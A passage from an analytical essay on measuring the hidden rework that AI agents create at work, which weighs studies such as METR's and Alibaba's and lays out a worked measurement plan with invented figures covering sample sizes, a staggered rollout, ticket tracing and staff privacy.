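A serious objection is that the costs in the table are real but don't show that agents are a lasting problem. New tools always disrupt work until people learn to use them, and some of the rework would have happened without AI because human work also needs correcting. Several of the cases support part of this objection.

Grudin agrees that the discomfort of a redesigned job is often temporary, because people hired later accept its requirements from the start. He suggests that programmers in the 1960s might have resented having to document their code, but by 1988 many considered it part of the job. Programmers still had to write the documentation after the discomfort faded, though it was worth the effort because it made software easier to maintain. If the payments clerk's successor learns on the first day to keep a private list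 of accounts, that work will also continue, and nobody will think of it as extra work caused by the supplier report.

METR's timing experiments are the best support for the objection, since the slowdown of early 2025 had probably become a speedup a year later. The developers may have learned to use AI better, or the tools may have improved. Either way, a company that expected the slowdown to last would have been wrong.

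The print shop is the clearest case of added work that persisted. Nearly a year into the contract, the London site was still working overtime every week, because practice couldn't change the software's rule of one operator per process. In Microsoft's projects, the extra rework became clear only about six months after Copilot's launch, though something else may have caused it. At cURL, the reports improved, but far more of them arrived, so the maintainers' workload grew.

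Better agents can increase the total hidden work even if each task creates less of it. Suppose rework falls from six minutes a task to three, while the number of tasks rises from 100 a month to 300. Total rework then rises from 10 hours a month to 15. The company may be pleased that three times as many tasks are finished, but whoever does the rework spends five more hours a month on it.

Adjustment may also have to start again when a company replaces one model with another, since METR's maintainers found different faults in different models' code. If the extra rework begins at 20 hours a month and halves every two months, it adds up to about 67 hours in the first year. If a new model arrives every four months and returns the rework to 20 hours a month, the total is about 154 hours. That second estimate is pessimistic, because a new model that makes fewer mistakes would require less rework.

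The objection also concerns the baseline, which METR addressed in its blind review. Roughly half of the agents' test-passing code was still unacceptable after METR adjusted for how often maintainers rejected human code. The studies of merged code found few or no extra repairs to agents' code.

In other studies, comparison with a baseline favors the agents or removes most of the apparent added work. Recipients of workslop would have spent most of the time anyway, according to the researchers' own figures. In *CoworkerBench*, professionals working without an AI assistant met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed 6.2% of their workdays, far below the best agents, though they were at a disadvantage because they were newcomers and in a hurry.

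No case fully answers both halves of the objection. Eight of the 17 people interviewed about the office agent had used it for a month or less, and the simulations only cover an agent's first workday. Xia and Miller came closest, since they had human code for comparison and a year of project history. But they counted changed lines instead of hours, and they used a single hazard ratio for the whole period, which can't show whether the extra repairs became less frequent.

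## A measurement plan for one organization, with numbers

A company can't use studies of other workplaces to learn whether its own agent saves time, but it can borrow their methods. The company and figures below are invented.

A company's AI agent closes 1,000 tickets a month and saves 12 minutes on each, so the dashboard shows a saving of 200 hours. Staff spend 40 hours a month instructing the agent and checking its work. The company picks 200 of the agent's closed tickets at random and traces what happened afterward. Of these, 36 (18%) caused later work, which took an average of 50 minutes per affected ticket. Of 200 similar tickets that people handled, 16 (8%) caused later work, with the same average.

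| | Calculation | Hours a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved (S) | 1,000 × 12 minutes | 200 |
| Supervision (V) | | 40 |
| Rework on the agent's tickets (R) | 1,000 × 18% × 50 minutes | 150 |
| Baseline (R₀) | 1,000 × 8% × 50 minutes | 67 |
| Net saving (B) | 200 − 40 − (150 − 67) | 77 |

A manager would report a saving of 160 hours if they ignored the rework, but only 10 if they counted the rework and forgot the baseline.

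### How far to trust the 77 hours

Part of the difference between 18% and 8% could be luck. Its standard error is

**√(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200) = 0.033**

The 95% interval is the 10-point difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 to 16.5 points. Each point is ten tickets a month, or 8.3 hours of rework, so the net saving is between about 22 and 131 hours a month.

Even that is too precise, because it treats the 50 minutes as exact. Suppose most problems took a few minutes and a few took half a day, giving a standard deviation of 50 minutes. The company can allow for this variation by averaging rework over all 200 tickets in each group, counting tickets that caused none as zero. The average is 9 minutes for the agent's tickets and 4 minutes for people's. The difference of 5 minutes has a standard error of about 2.5 minutes, so the result could be anything from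 a loss of 3 hours a month to a saving of 157 hours.

*Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI-assisted workflows, recommends reporting the full distribution of times, including downstream rework, because averages can overstate an organization's gains. For the payments clerk, one problem that takes 250 minutes on the last day of the month is much worse than 50 problems that take five minutes each, even though the total time is the same.

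The 12 minutes saved per ticket may be the least reliable number. If the agent saves only 7.4 minutes a ticket, the net saving is zero. The developers in METR's first experiment misjudged their own time by more than that difference, so the company should time a sample of tickets instead of asking staff to estimate.

The organization should also compare total hours, because the effect on a typical task can differ from the effect on the total. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyzed METR's 246 tasks and found that AI made a typical task take 19% longer and raised total hours by 24%.

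### How many tickets to trace

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tickets needed in each group is about

**7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of tickets that cause rework. Detecting 8% against 18% takes about 175 tickets per group, so 200 is enough. Detecting 8% against 11% takes about 1,500.

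The company could decide whether to keep the agent without detecting the smaller difference, because 25 more hours of rework a month would still leave a saving of 135 hours. But if all 25 hours fell on the payments clerk, she would lose more than three working days a month, and a study with 200 tickets per group would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

These numbers assume that tickets are independent, but tickets from the same team tend to have similar outcomes. If the company traces *m* tickets from each team, it has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* ranges from 0, if outcomes within a team are no more alike than outcomes across teams, to 1, if all of a team's tickets have the same outcome. The table assumes 20 tickets per team.

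| Similarity (*ρ*) | Multiplier | Tickets per group, 8% against 18% | Tickets per group, 8% against 11% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 175 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 208 | 1,785 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 341 | 2,925 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 508 | 4,350 |

If the original 200 tickets in each group came from ten teams with a within-team similarity of 0.05, the interval for the difference would widen to between 0.9 and 19.1 points. The net saving would then lie between about 1 and 153 hours, even if we treat the 50 minutes as exact.

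Tracing more tickets from the same teams soon stops helping. At a similarity of 0.05, one team can never provide more information than 20 independent tickets. Detecting a difference between 8% and 11% would therefore take more than 75 teams in each group, which few companies have.

Randomly assigning each team's tickets to the agent or to people removes much of the problem, because a team with unusually messy records then affects both groups. The calculation still has to allow for the agent working better in some teams than in others. Lijo simulated a study of 16 workers with 15 tasks each and found that 95% intervals that ignored such differences contained the true effect 88% of the time.

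### Watch and ask before counting

Before the agent starts work, the company should observe the people who use the results of the tickets it will handle. In the supplier report example, that means sitting with the payments clerk and the buyer as well as the purchasing staff who open the tickets. The observation should include the end of a month, because that is the only time the clerk uses the duplicate rows.

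Interviews can cover what the observers miss. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests a "pre-mortem", in which participants assume that a project has failed and propose plausible reasons. The clerk might say that someone had tidied the supplier list and she could no longer tell the accounts apart. She might also not think of this, since people often can't describe the coordinating they do.

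### Define rework with the people who do it

The clerk, the buyer and the maintainer should then help write the definition. A useful test is whether the work would have been unnecessary if the original ticket had gone well. Reversing a change and explaining a late payment that the change caused both pass this test, but adding a feature that somebody has just thought of doesn't.

Counting whatever the software already records can be misleading. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test, with about 2,700 users, of a new version of a conversational assistant. Responses classed as routing the user to a human after the user had asked for one fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, but the rate at which conversations actually reached a human fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. An estimate of the staff's workload based on the first measure would have overstated the reduction.

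Software teams can use an existing measure from DORA, a research program on software delivery. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines the deployment rework rate as the share of deployments (releases of software to its users) that are unplanned and result from an incident. DORA had long tracked the share of deployments that fail. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that DORA added the rework rate in 2024 because its researchers believed the failure rate was a proxy for the amount of rework.

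The measure takes little effort to collect and is worth keeping, especially since DORA's own research found that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). One weakness for finding hidden work is that it is a rate. If an agent helps the team make many more deployments, the rate can fall even as the number of repairs grows.

It also counts only deployments, so it would leave out the clerk's morning and the buyer's phone call. It would include the maintainer's reversal only if the team treated the missing rows as an incident.

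### Record a baseline

Before deploying the agent, the company should use the same definition to trace a sample of tickets that people handled. It should also record how they handled them, since "without the agent" may mean an experienced buyer on one team and a temporary worker on another.

Time diaries can add data on hours to this baseline. For two weeks, including a month end, people note what they are working on and what made it necessary. METR suggests combining time-use studies with carefully worded surveys now that experiments have become harder to run. If twenty people each spend five minutes a day on their diaries, the total is about 17 hours. They should make entries during the day, because late entries were much less accurate in the operating-room study.

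### Stagger the rollout

If every team gets the agent on the same day, the company can compare only before and after. It can keep a comparison group for longer by drawing lots to decide which teams start first. Researchers call this design a stepped wedge. Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard (2019), in *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*, illustrate it with ten groups that switch over in five steps. The switch goes in only one direction, so nobody has to give up the new system after getting used to it. With 20 teams, the schedule might be:

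| Month | Teams with the agent | Teams still waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 |

If new invoicing rules raise rework in month 4, comparing teams within that month keeps the company from blaming the agent for the increase. By month 5, the first four teams have used the agent for four months and the newest four have just started, so the company can also see whether the extra rework fades with practice.

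If the organization didn't draw lots, enthusiastic teams would volunteer first, and they may write tickets more or less carefully than the others. Staff who only have to wait may also object less than METR's developers, some of whom refused to work without AI.

Rework that crosses team boundaries can distort the comparison. If purchasing has the agent and payments is still waiting for it, the morning a payments clerk loses to rework makes payments look worse. The company should therefore count rework against the team whose ticket caused it, whoever does the work.

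Alibaba ran a simple version of this design in August 2024 with a customer service agent, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The company recorded 14 days of baseline data for 647 workers, then gave the agent to 302 of them, chosen at random, for 17 days. The agent handled some standard chats while these workers supervised it and dealt with their other customers. As a measure of unresolved problems, the researchers tracked whether customers came back about the same issue within seven days.

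Chats of the kind the agent could handle were 16.8% shorter for workers who had it, with no significant change in repeat contacts. Customers' ratings of these chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, a decline that could not be seen from chat length or repeat contacts. Customers came back after 43% of all chats, so without a comparison group the organization could easily have blamed the agent for a lot of repeat work.

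The same workers' remaining chats became slightly faster, and the ratings of those chats rose by 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to workers having more spare attention. An agent can therefore change the quality of the work people do alongside it, which is a reason to take the baseline from teams that don't have the agent yet.

Counting repeat contacts within seven days would not have caught the supplier problem, which first appeared at the end of the month and affected colleagues. Alibaba also gave the agent to everyone the day after the experiment ended, so it had no comparison group for effects that appeared later.

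### Trace finished tickets to other people and later dates

The company should draw its sample from all closed tickets, because a sample drawn from complaints would miss problems nobody reported. It should wait about 45 days after each ticket closes, so that at least one month end has passed. The tracer then looks for later tickets and changes involving the same report, and asks the people who use the report whether the original change made any work for them.

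Applied to the supplier report, with times assumed for each step, the trace might find:

| Days after closing | Later work | Time | How the tracer finds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Clerk sorts invoices by account | 3.5 hours | Asks people who use the report |
| 13 | Buyer explains a late payment | 1 hour | Asks the clerk who else was affected |
| 21 | Maintainer reverses part of the change | 30 minutes | Searches for later changes to the program |
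| Every month | Clerk updates her own list | 10 minutes | Watches the month-end close |

The first three items add up to five hours, six times the average for a ticket that caused rework. Someone who searched only the ticket system would have found 30 minutes.

The tracer can miss people nobody thought to ask, so it helps to work backward as well, from a sample of diary entries about unexpected work to the cause of each. Patterns in event logs, such as batches of late entries, can also suggest where to look.

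Lijo recommends checking the final work without knowing which group it came from. The people answering the tracer's questions shouldn't know either, since someone who dislikes the agent may remember its mistakes better. They may guess anyway if the agent has a recognizable style.

### Set a threshold before seeing the results

Lijo proposes a number that makes the decision easier, the break-even defect cost. It is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks with a defect. After supervision, the agent saves 9.6 minutes a ticket, so the figure is

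**9.6 ÷ 0.10 = 96 minutes**

The agent is worth using if each additional problem adds less than 96 minutes of work on average. The measured average is 50, which leaves some room for harm that the tracer missed. Lijo applies the same calculation to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model did it badly. They finished sooner but gave more wrong answers, and AI saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

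The company might decide to continue only if the whole 95% interval for the net saving is above zero. It must also decide in advance how to calculate the interval, because managers who choose the method after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the decision they want. If the calculation assumes that tickets are independent and every repair takes 50 minutes, the lower end of the interval is a saving of 22 hours and the agent passes. If it allows repair times to vary, the lower end is a loss of 3 hours and the company has to trace more tickets.

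The organization should also set a limit for each person, such as requiring action if anyone spends more than five hours a month reworking the agent's output. Otherwise, a large total saving could justify any burden on the clerk.

The organization could keep the agent and give only some kinds of ticket back to people. Suppose 20 of the 200 traced tickets concerned supplier or payment records, and 12 of those caused later work, compared with 24 of the other 180. Giving all supplier and payment tickets back to people would raise the net saving from 77 to 104 hours a month, assuming people's 8% rework rate also holds for these tickets.

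However, that category may look worst partly by chance, because the company picked it after seeing the results. The company should trace a new sample before relying on the 104 hours. It can also reduce human checks where the agent does well. If 59 randomly chosen password resets caused no later work, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all resets do.

The UK guidance advises repeating evaluations as a system evolves and recording which AI model was in use. The *Magenta Book*, the government's general evaluation manual, likewise recommends checking whether changes last. When the model changes, the organization has good reason to trace another sample.

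### What measurement costs the staff

The plan takes about 206 hours, nearly three months of the estimated net saving. Tracing 400 tickets at 20 minutes each takes 133 hours, four days of observation take 32, 12 one-hour interviews with two people in each take 24, and the diaries take 17. Tracing only 100 tickets per group would take 67 fewer hours, but the interval for the extra rework would then reach 19.2 points. That is just enough to eliminate the saving, so the smaller study might not show whether there is a net saving.

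A diary that shows how the clerk spent her morning also shows her manager the rest of her day. Star and Strauss, in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, treat visibility as something people negotiate, because it can bring recognition for neglected work but also expose workers to surveillance. Suchman argues in *Making work visible* (2016, first published in 1995) that any representation of work is an interpretation, whether the workers or outside designers produce it. A manager could read "two hours on the phone to suppliers" as wasted time, while the buyer who made the calls would say they prevented a dispute.

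The company can let staff keep the named records and check the descriptions of their work, and give managers only totals for each cause. This protects people less well in small departments, because a total for "sorting supplier accounts" identifies the payments clerk if there is only one.

**Punishment for disclosed workarounds.** The clerk's spreadsheet may break a rule about where staff can keep bank details. If her manager disciplines her for it, her colleagues will stop mentioning their own workarounds, and the next study will find fewer even though just as many exist. A written promise not to punish anyone for a workaround disclosed to the tracer would help. But the company can't sensibly extend that promise to fraud or serious danger, so people may hide the workarounds the company most needs to know about. For example, a nurse who carries copies of patients' barcodes would have good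 reason to doubt that the promise covered her.

The common pitfalls Harvey lists for DORA's measures include setting them as goals, which encourages teams to game them, and using them to compete with other teams. If a team's bonus depended on keeping rework below 10%, a maintainer could label a reversal as an improvement or wait until day 46 to make it. Harvey recommends several measures with some tension between them. The company could track the rework rate alongside diary hours and repeat requests, leave all three out of bonuses, and have someone outside the team do the tracing.

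An outside tracer still depends on what colleagues choose to say. Even without a bonus, the threshold gives people a reason to underreport rework if they want to keep the agent, or overreport it if they want the agent gone.
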